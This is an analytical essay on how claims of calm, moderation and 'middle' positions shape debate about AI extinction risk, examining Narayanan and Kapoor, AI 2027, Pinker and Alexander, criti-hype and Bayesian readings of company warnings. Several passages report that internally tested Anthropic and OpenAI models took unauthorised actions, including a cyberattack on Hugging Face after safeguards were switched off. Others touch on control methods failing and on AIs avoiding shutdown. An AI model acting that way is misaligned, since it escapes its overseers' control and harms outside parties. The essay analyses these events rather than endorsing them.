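# How claims of calm balance shape which AI risks get taken seriously

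## What a claim of calm balance is and who makes it

A writer makes a claim of calm balance by presenting themselves as moderate, sober or free of hype, and offering this as a reason to believe them. Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. Claims of calm balance are common in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from effectively zero to more likely than not, and there are no past cases to check them against. Readers who can't check the estimates look for other signs of whom to trust, and composure is easy to notice.

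The dispute matters more than it did a few years ago because of what AI systems can now do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported the release before outside experts had confirmed the proof, and recalled the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had announced in September. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Nolan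 (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally have also taken unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Tone, place and evidence

A claim of calm balance usually combines a tone, a position in a debate and a claim about evidence. The author sounds sober, patient and practical, and takes a position between two extremes, typically utopians and people who predict doom. The author also claims that the danger is small, or that nobody has shown it to be large.

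Only the claim about evidence describes the danger itself. The claim of sobriety describes the speaker, and the claim to a middle position describes where the speaker stands relative to other people, so it can stop being true when their views change. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) listed at least three extremes: people warning of doomsday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, and Meredith Whittaker, a firm critic of the industry. The newsletter's author thought that having three extremes would make a nuanced middle very hard to find. But the number of camps had no bearing on how dangerous the AI systems of June 2023 were.

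Readers also can't predict from a text's tone what it will claim about the evidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He states the figure flatly, claims no precision for it, and gives as his reason that several basic disputes about AI remain open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Yet MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is mildly worded, saying that the institute's researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

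Dismissals of AI risk can also be overexcited. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) assures readers that "the most magical age in human history" is coming, not extinction.

Some people who think the danger is serious also claim calm balance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, a figure that also appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023, but he also warns readers against "doomerism" and asks for a "sober, fact-based" discussion of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was presenting himself as the reasonable one between two extremes, in a situation Mowshowitz considers lopsided.

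Calm language can blur the difference between estimating that a risk is small and observing that nobody has proved it is large. People who expect catastrophe often agree with the second claim. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and Irving would accept that about his own 50%. He thinks the open questions will stay open until it is too late to change course, so he sees the lack of proof as a reason to pause AI development now. Someone else could see it as a reason to wait. Deciding between these positions means comparing the harm of an unnecessary pause with the harm of waiting too long, and how calm each side sounds is irrelevant to that comparison.

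### The harms and the groups

The dispute is about two kinds of harm. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance or fraud. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of existential risk involve superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

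Writers disagree about the vocabulary of AI risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that some writers keep "existential" for human extinction while others use it for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community. They also object to calling present harms "near-term", since bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and to calling loss of control "long-term", since it may do serious damage within a decade. "Safety" has a similar problem, because bias is a safety matter for a person whom a biased police system singles out.

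Three groups do most of the arguing:

- AI ethics is the research community that works mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms. Its members tend to call exaggerated the power of the technology and the extinction scenarios that depend on that power.
- AI safety is the research community that works mainly on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Its members tend to call exaggerated the weight that others give to present harms when extinction is possible.
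- Industry here means the companies that build AI and the people who invest in them. Its optimists tend to call exaggerated any harm, present or future, that would justify slowing down.

These tendencies have many exceptions. Some of the loudest warnings of 2026 came from inside the leading companies. Bristow and colleagues describe the ethics and safety camps as stereotypes that overlap and leave out many people, and they note that people within each camp disagree. Still, they found hostility on both sides. Critics of AI safety have called its concerns fearmongering and pseudo-religious. People in AI safety have called present harms "pet issues", and some compare an exclusive focus on them to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Andreessen connected worries about bias and hate speech in AI with older fights over social media and told builders to reject "niche morality".

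The disagreement is partly about probability and partly about values. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. People in AI safety also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while people in AI ethics lean towards protecting those who already carry most of the burdens. So "exaggerated" can mean that a probability estimate is too high or that a subject gets too much attention. Evidence about AI could settle the first complaint but only partly settle the second, because two people who agree on every probability may still rank the harms differently.

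Commentators outside the three groups make the claim too. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry has imposed. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined a public debate for money against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker said that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Two months later, Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He gave the passage the heading "Really? Really?" and remarked that the year its authors considered most likely was about six weeks away, though the passage sets the killing in mid-2030.

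### The deletion test

A reader can separate the claims about AI in such writing from the rest by striking out words that describe the speaker, the rivals or the manner of the discussion. A word can be struck out if removing it doesn't change which facts about AI would have to be true for the sentence to be true. The reader can then list the remaining claims and look for the reason the author gives for each. Pinker's heading, for instance, can be struck out without removing any argument.

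An essay from the AI newsletter of the news site Quartz suits the test well because its writer is so open about taking the middle. The writer sets Andreessen's promises of liberation against researchers who sign letters about extinction, complains that the two camps are "drowning out everyone else", and recommends "the boring middle". The framework comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. The words to strike include "boring middle", "middle path", "dramatic appeal", "careful, deliberate work", the praise of "patience, empiricism" and the remark that all this is "harder than prophecy". These claims about risk remain:

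1. The printing press, electricity and the internet changed the world over decades, which gave societies time to respond.
2. If AI follows that pattern, people can manage it with the kinds of rules that made food and aviation safe.
3. There is no need to prepare for a superintelligent AI taking over the world. People should think about discrimination in hiring, the erosion of the free press and lost jobs.
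4. Planners should still allow for unlikely disasters, as banks and builders do, so long as they don't plan only for those.
5. If society bets on apocalypse or utopia and neither arrives, it will have spent years on the wrong conversation.

The writer also says that extreme stories help AI companies raise money and escape oversight. That may be so, but this is a point about motives and doesn't change how large the risk is.

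Claim 1 is ordinary economic history. Almost everything the essay implies about AI's danger depends on the "if" in claim 2. The writer supports that "if" with no evidence about any actual AI system or the speed of progress, and relies on Narayanan and Kapoor instead. Claims 3 and 4 are also in tension, since a society that allows for unlikely disasters would make at least some preparation for a takeover. The writer admits that nobody knows how this will play out, which fits claim 4 much better than claim 3. The aviation comparison is limited because flying became safe partly through decades of crash investigations, which are possible only if investigators survive the accident. Claim 5 covers only the downside of preparing for a catastrophe that never comes. The writer may be right that AI will follow the old pattern, but calling a view "middle" doesn't help a reader find out.

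The procedure works the same way on alarm. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a long post on X. Both Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quoted from it. In those passages "earnestly", "racing straight", "gambling with our lives" and "Do not underestimate the power of this technology" can all go. So can Coxon's assurance that the warning "is not a marketing stunt", which is about motives, like the Quartz writer's remark on fundraising. That leaves:

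1. People who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
2. Many executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose milder words for the press.
3. No other human activity is as dangerous.
4. AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field and acquire real power and resources.
5. Progress in these areas is not slowing.

Claims 1 and 2 are about what people think and say. Two serving colleagues backed claim 1 in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern rises with seniority. Their statements show that people hold the belief, and its being held by well-placed people is some evidence of the risk,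 though indirect. Claim 3 comes with no support. Claims 4 and 5 are about the world, and the mathematical results and unauthorised hacks of 2026 are directly relevant to them. The quoted passages give no reason why systems with these abilities would use them to kill people. Hubinger came closer to giving a reason when he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

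Some alarming statements contain almost nothing but a claim. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, holds that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. This is about as extreme as a claim can be, but it is specific enough that a critic can attack its dependence on current techniques or the words "most likely".

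Other words are hard to sort. "Normal" in "normal technology" is soothing but also conveys a prediction that AI will change society gradually, and "superhuman" is frightening but also names a level of ability. Words like these should stay, with the prediction or level of ability spelled out. The test also can't show that tone is worthless as a signal. If calm speakers have been right more often than alarmed ones, a calm tone is some evidence for a view, even before anyone reads the argument. The forecasting record can help to decide whether they have.

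### Evidence or social position

A speaker's calm may depend on the evidence or on the speaker's social position, meaning their job, field, employer and audience. The test is whether new findings alone would change the calm, or a new job or audience alone. Coxon's second claim, though it is one former employee's account, gives an example of calm that depends on social position. It describes executives who sound frightened in private and sensible in the press, while knowing the same things in both settings.

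A researcher may be calm both because they have studied the case for catastrophe and found it weak, and because they know colleagues would think less of anyone who found it strong. This social pressure does not refute the researcher's reading of the evidence. But it does make their calm, on its own, less informative to an outsider, because they might have sounded just as calm if the evidence had been more alarming.

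Warnings can raise a speaker's reputation too. Bristow and colleagues mention a widespread bias that makes pessimists look intelligent and optimists naive. At the AI companies, inside knowledge and financial interest are especially hard to separate, because employees see models that the public has not seen and work for firms that are preparing to sell shares, in Anthropic's case at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Critics told Axios that the warnings are hype meant to raise valuations and to invite regulation that favours the dominant firms. The Axios reporters, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, thought it reckless not to take the warnings seriously, although they also called them impossible to validate. Marks observed that senior staff worry more, which fits either explanation, since senior staff know more and probably also have a larger stake in the company's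 success.

The informative cases are those in which a speaker's stated view conflicts with their interests. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world and said he was leaving the industry. This is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right.

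## How a position is made to look like the middle

An author can make a view look like the middle by choosing two extreme views, describing them as alike, and placing their own between them. The author, or quite often the reader, then treats that position as a reason to believe the view. But an author's place in a debate, like an author's calm, is a fact about the author rather than evidence for the view. The move is hard to spot because nobody has to say anything false.

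The last step is an argument to moderation, the fallacy of treating a position as true because it lies between two others. If one engineer says a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and another says 4, the average of 22 does not show that the bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry.

False balance is a related fault in journalism, in which reporters give two sides equal weight although the evidence heavily favours one. The usual example is climate coverage that gave a few dozen dissenting scientists the same airtime as the tens of thousands who disagreed with them. The two faults work together, since the audience takes the two sides as the extremes and assumes the truth lies halfway between them. But a critic who complains of false balance has to know which side the evidence favours. Critics of climate coverage can point to an overwhelming consensus, but there is none on AI catastrophe, so the complaint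 there often just restates the critic's own view of the risk.

### Choosing the poles and the average

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%. But because the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, it is just as natural to use the geometric mean, 1%, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. A writer could call either number the middle, even though the first is about five times the second.

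| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Arithmetic middle | Geometric middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 5.00% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 25.05% | 2.2% |
| 0% | 99% | 49.5% | 0% |

If the lower forecaster switches to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of about thirty. If the higher forecaster goes up to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises fivefold, while the geometric mean only about doubles. A lower estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the higher estimate is. So a writer who can choose both the two extremes and the type of average can reach almost any number and still look moderate.

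To choose between the two averages on principle, a reader needs a view about why the forecasters differ. A reader who thinks that exactly one of them understands the situation, and can't tell which, should use the arithmetic mean, which is half of 0.1% plus half of 10%. A reader who thinks both are misjudging the same evidence by some unknown factor has more reason to use the geometric mean.

An estimate that sounds extreme, such as 10%, may be common among AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They may all be wrong, but a "moderate" estimate of 5.05% would be lower than most of their answers.

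### When the middle is better supported

Averaging works when people err independently. If two people guess the height of a 100-metre tower as 80 and 130 metres, their errors are 20 and 30 metres, but the average guess, 105, is off by only 5. If they guess 120 and 130, the average guess is off by 25, which is no better than their average error. Averaging two unbiased estimates with independent errors of the same typical size reduces that size by about 29%, but if the two errors are always equal, averaging doesn't reduce them at all.

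A position on AI deserves extra credit for being in the middle if the people on either side have made independent mistakes in opposite directions. That is hard to establish when everyone in the debate reads the same papers and watches the same products. A middle position can also have good evidence of its own, and then it doesn't need the extra credit.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known recent case is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Early on, they contrast normal technology with "both utopian and dystopian visions of the future of AI", which in their view both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also set the essay against two extremes, presenting it as a reply to "boosters and doomers". "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI may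 well cause human extinction.

Utopians and pessimists often share the assumption that AI will become highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Since they disagree about nearly everything else, their agreement is, if anything, mild evidence for the assumption rather than a sign that it is mistaken, unless they all got it from the same source.

The essay is also near the middle only on the scale from "AI will be wonderful" to "AI will be terrible". On the question of how fast and how far AI will change the world, it is at one end and *AI 2027* is at the other. *Understanding AI as a social technology* recounts that the columnist Ezra Klein used the two texts to stand for two visions of the coming years, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) also set them side by side. The pairing was partly luck. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to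 understanding AI as normal technology* that their essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027* by coincidence, because the date depended on a symposium.

In the same guide, they warn against splitting the difference with *AI 2027*, because the two texts describe different causal processes and mixing them could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". This is a good reason not to assume that the truth lies between the two. Yet a few lines later they suggest that readers looking for a moderate position may find that their essay is "already the middle ground". They are right that many people outside Silicon Valley are more sceptical than they are, but that again only describes where their view falls in the range of opinion.

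Without the contrast, the essay still has three arguments, about slow diffusion, control and resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little productivity from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Readers can check these claims without having an opinion about utopians or doomers.

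The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace, and that cautious hospitals are the wrong place to look. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions differ, which may explain much of the gap, but the two sides still can't agree on what doctors were already doing.

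*AI 2027* treats AI companies as the most important adopters, followed by governments and armed forces. A company can use its own models to speed up its research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence about jobs and productivity but much weaker evidence about whether a company could build something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The critique *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

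Narayanan and Kapoor look for ways to control AI that lie between trusting a model's aims and having a person approve every action, such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what each system can access. In the guide, they say that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims doesn't seem particularly hard. Their argument depends on the prediction that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. To their credit, they made this prediction testable by forecasting that AI will not clearly beat trained human teams at predicting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

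Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, since intelligence has many dimensions. The *AI 2027* team replies with a parody paper that uses the same reasoning to claim to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Length, weight and volume can rank two objects differently, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The parody answers the doubt about coherence, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent system could defeat its controls. The unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 are more relevant to that question, and suggest that control is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

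Resilience means preparing institutions to react to harms that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to drastic measures against superintelligence because they think those measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. People who expect catastrophe can support resilience too, but it helps only with disasters that leave time to respond. The case against drastic measures, like the one in the Quartz essay, includes only the downsides of preparing for a catastrophe that never comes.

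Even if all three arguments succeed, they don't establish how large the existential risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A homeowner's median year has no house fire, but people still buy insurance. Someone could accept the whole essay as a description of what will probably happen and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster.

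In the label "AI as Normal Technology", the word "normal" depends most on the contrast with the superintelligence view. The guide concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but explains that "normal" was meant to signal an alternative to that view. It calls its core thesis almost tautological. The thesis is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets the normal-technology view as predicting systems that can replace humans in much of their work within a few decades, and calls "normal" the wrong word for that. A reviewer for Jotwell admired the label as a future catchphrase and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Readers who remember only the label will come away with a much stronger claim than the thesis supports.

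### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the *AI 2027* authors. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, had attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

The statement is a better model for a middle position than an average of the two sides' forecasts, because neither side had to change its forecast. It sets out conditional claims that both sides already believed. It defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that AI will not be normal at all if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. Most of their disagreement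 is about whether and when it will arrive.

They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should not give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic". These views differ greatly from the Quartz writer's advice not to prepare for an AI takeover.

Real disagreements remain. *AI 2027* expects methods of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman, and automated AI research to set off very fast progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world testing and data would slow such systems, though the guide admits that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself this way. As of November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI to 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates when the scenario was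 published. They cited recent events and a better model, which are the right kind of reasons for moving towards an opponent's view. In June 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still describing AI as "transformative but normal technology".

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after that forecast, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematics counts as science, both sides were wrong in the same direction, and averaging their views could not have corrected the error.

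### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how history works. They divide writers into transformationalists, who think AGI is coming and will remake society, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider this change inevitable. Weaker ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Some sceptics accept long-range forecasting but predict more gradual change. Others distrust long-range forecasting altogether, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited a forecast of AI's effects to ten years.

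Forecasters have been wrong both when they expected growth to accelerate without limit and when they expected it to level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would shoot up "to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. A forecast that growth will level off rests on an assumption about history just as much as a forecast that it will explode, even though it looks more sober.

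Fisher and Severini find that the debate depends on three questions that scientific proof can't settle: whether intelligence can be non-biological and people would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They put the heavier burden on transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three. This is fair to anyone who says that transformation is certain, but much less fair to someone who thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, because that person can still doubt every one of those answers. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has to be very confident that AI won't become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or that it will be safe if it does.

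Fisher and Severini's three possible futures also have a tempting middle. In "stagnation" obstacles grow faster than innovations, in "singularity" innovations grow faster than obstacles, and in the "steady state" the two roughly keep pace. The steady state requires two different processes to stay matched for decades, so it is a mistake to pick it because it is in the centre and sounds moderate. Fisher and Severini avoid this mistake by treating the three as ideal types and allowing for cycles.

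Narayanan and Kapoor trace much of today's confidence about AGI, among both hopeful and fearful writers, to the Singularitarian movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose members expected machine intelligence to bring runaway technological progress. This history does help their case in one respect. If both groups of writers inherited their confidence from the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

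### Pinker on safety and doom

A writer can also create a middle position by dividing a worry into a respectable part and a foolish part. The subtitle of Pinker's November 2026 essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published two months earlier, calls the dangers of AI real, but in the letter Pinker stands by the claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". This places Pinker between people who see no danger and people who expect extinction.

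The distinction between "safety" and "doom" is useful up to a point, since an engineer can build safeguards without thinking extinction likely. But the two aren't rival theories of how AI works. Alignment research matters to people who worry about accidents and to people who worry about extinction. They differ over how probable and how severe the harm could be, which are both matters of degree. Readers can't judge from the labels where in that range the evidence points.

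The choice of examples matters too. Pinker's letter singles out the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses human bodies as raw material, and the November essay opens with the biological weapons of *AI 2027*. Any story that detailed is improbable. Suppose the total risk is 10%, spread evenly over twenty separate routes to disaster. Each route then has a probability of 0.5%, so a critic could correctly call each one very unlikely without lowering the total. Alarmed writers benefit from the opposite error, because vivid details make a scenario feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely.

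Pinker also makes an argument that doesn't depend on contrasting his position with extremes. He says that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it must observe and experiment to learn much about the world. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at a wide range of tasks, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at problems like adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 solved them easily.

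The evidence of 2026 favours Alexander on ability. Pinker's point about experiments still applies in biology and engineering, where an AI has to wait for physical results, but it applies less in mathematics or hacking, where an AI can check much of its work on a computer. Like Coxon, Alexander needs a separate argument for why a more capable AI would kill anyone.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, notes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Robbins also quotes Pinker calling Alexander's risk estimates "moods with decimal points". That complaint is fair because there are no past cases to go on, but it applies equally to "preposterous", which implies a probability close to zero.

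## Explaining a warning by the speaker's motives or emotions

Some critics answer a warning about AI by explaining why someone would give it. They may say that the speaker has a product to sell, and that warning AI could end civilisation makes the product sound powerful. Or they may say that the speaker is panicking, or belongs to a group whose members frighten each other. Either explanation may be true, but rejecting a claim merely because of its source is a genetic fallacy. Motives still matter to readers who can't check the evidence and have to rely on someone's word, because motives affect how far that person can be trusted.

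### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour quotes the definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, Vinsel was complaining about critics who take developers' extravagant claims at face value and repeat them as predictions of certain doom. For example, critics who claimed that targeted adverts control people's minds were accepting the industry's doubtful boasts about how well its adverts worked. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a related complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that scholars who deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the newest and most hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet.

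Vinsel used "criti-hype" to criticise the critics, but by autumn 2026 writers were applying it to the companies' own warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of a technology, and Seymour uses it in much the same way. Calling a warning criti-hype in Vinsel's sense requires showing that the seller's claims are inflated, for instance by measuring how little an advert changes what people buy. The newer sense is mainly about the seller's purpose, so writers can easily forget that they still have to show the claims are inflated.

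The commercial explanation goes back at least to 2023. That March, an open letter asked AI developers to pause work on more powerful systems, and UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied Vinsel's word to the way the media spread the letter's claims. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, who called the statement a "look at me" by software people. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!"

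The argument returned in September 2026, after Coxon resigned and Hubinger published his estimate. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails. Serazio adds that the risk can still be real and that the people giving warnings may not intend to sell anything.

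The science writer Philip Ball is also more careful than his headlines. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he says that alarm may turn into salesmanship, but he doesn't think the claims are purely cynical. He and Seymour both believe that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. The remaining charge, that a sincere warning also works as an advert, is much weaker than an accusation of lying. It doesn't show that the warning is wrong, just as insurers' profits from flood warnings don't affect how often rivers flood.

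Seymour and Ball also have arguments about AI itself. Seymour writes that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. He thinks that engineers who speak of its goals are describing regularities in its output, and that the extinction story treats those regularities as real causes that can generate new goals, such as avoiding shutdown. But the danger doesn't require a machine with an inner life. A thermostat heats the room without one, and a system whose outputs reliably push towards some result can do damage whether or not anyone calls that tendency a goal.

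Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its model a route to the internet. These facts can change an estimate of the risk, because they suggest that careless engineering contributed a lot to the incident. They are only partly comforting, since many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe also involve careless engineers. Ball also asks how Hubinger arrived at his 10%, which more interviewers should have done. A few weeks later, Ball argued in Prospect that the real answer to the warnings lies in how the industry frames the subject rather than in the numbers. But a reader who rejects the industry's framing still doesn't know whether 10% is too high.

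### What a sales motive does to a warning

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if it were false. Here the hypothesis is that AI is seriously dangerous, and the evidence is that an AI company says so.

If a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, then out of 1,000 worlds that look the same to that reader, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. If a company has a 90% chance of issuing a warning whether or not there is danger, because warnings help sales, it warns in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 810 of the safe ones. AI is dangerous in 90 of the 900 worlds with a warning, which is still 10%, so the warning gives the reader no reason to change their estimate.

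Now suppose the company warns with probability 0.9 if there is danger and 0.45 if there isn't. It warns in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 405 of the 900 safe ones, so the probability of danger given a warning is 90/495, or about 18%. The company's sales motive is still strong enough to cause false warnings in nearly half of the safe worlds, but its warning almost doubles the estimate from 10%.

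A warning would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. If the probabilities were reversed, the company would warn in 45 dangerous worlds and 810 safe ones, and the estimate would fall to about 5%.

| What the company says | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
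| Warning, given regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Warning, likelier if there is danger | 0.9 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Warning, likelier if there is none | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Reassurance, given regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Reassurance, likelier if AI is safe | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5% |

So a sales motive can cancel a warning's weight, but that only returns the reader to the 10% they started with. Critics who go from "they would say that anyway" to "so the risk is negligible" have taken an extra step, because a commentator's unreliability is a reason to disregard their claim, not to believe the opposite. The subheading of Ball's September essay comes close to taking this step when it says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

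The third row makes some sense. A company might keep quiet about a truly dangerous product for fear of lawsuits and regulation, and might exaggerate the danger of a weak one. Serazio hints at something like this when he says the sales pitch became more frenzied as the economics of AI became more precarious. The suspicion may have been fair in 2023, but it is harder to maintain in late 2026, when a company that wants to look powerful can point to famous mathematical problems its models have solved.

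A company's silence is also evidence. The company in the second row says nothing in 10 dangerous worlds and 495 safe ones, so its silence should lower the reader's estimate of danger to about 2%. Anyone who would have found the company's silence reassuring has to find its warning at least somewhat worrying.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and people will disagree about them. But the rule shows that it would help to know whether companies with the same interests say different things, and whether people keep saying what they said before when their interests change.

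### The case for suspicion

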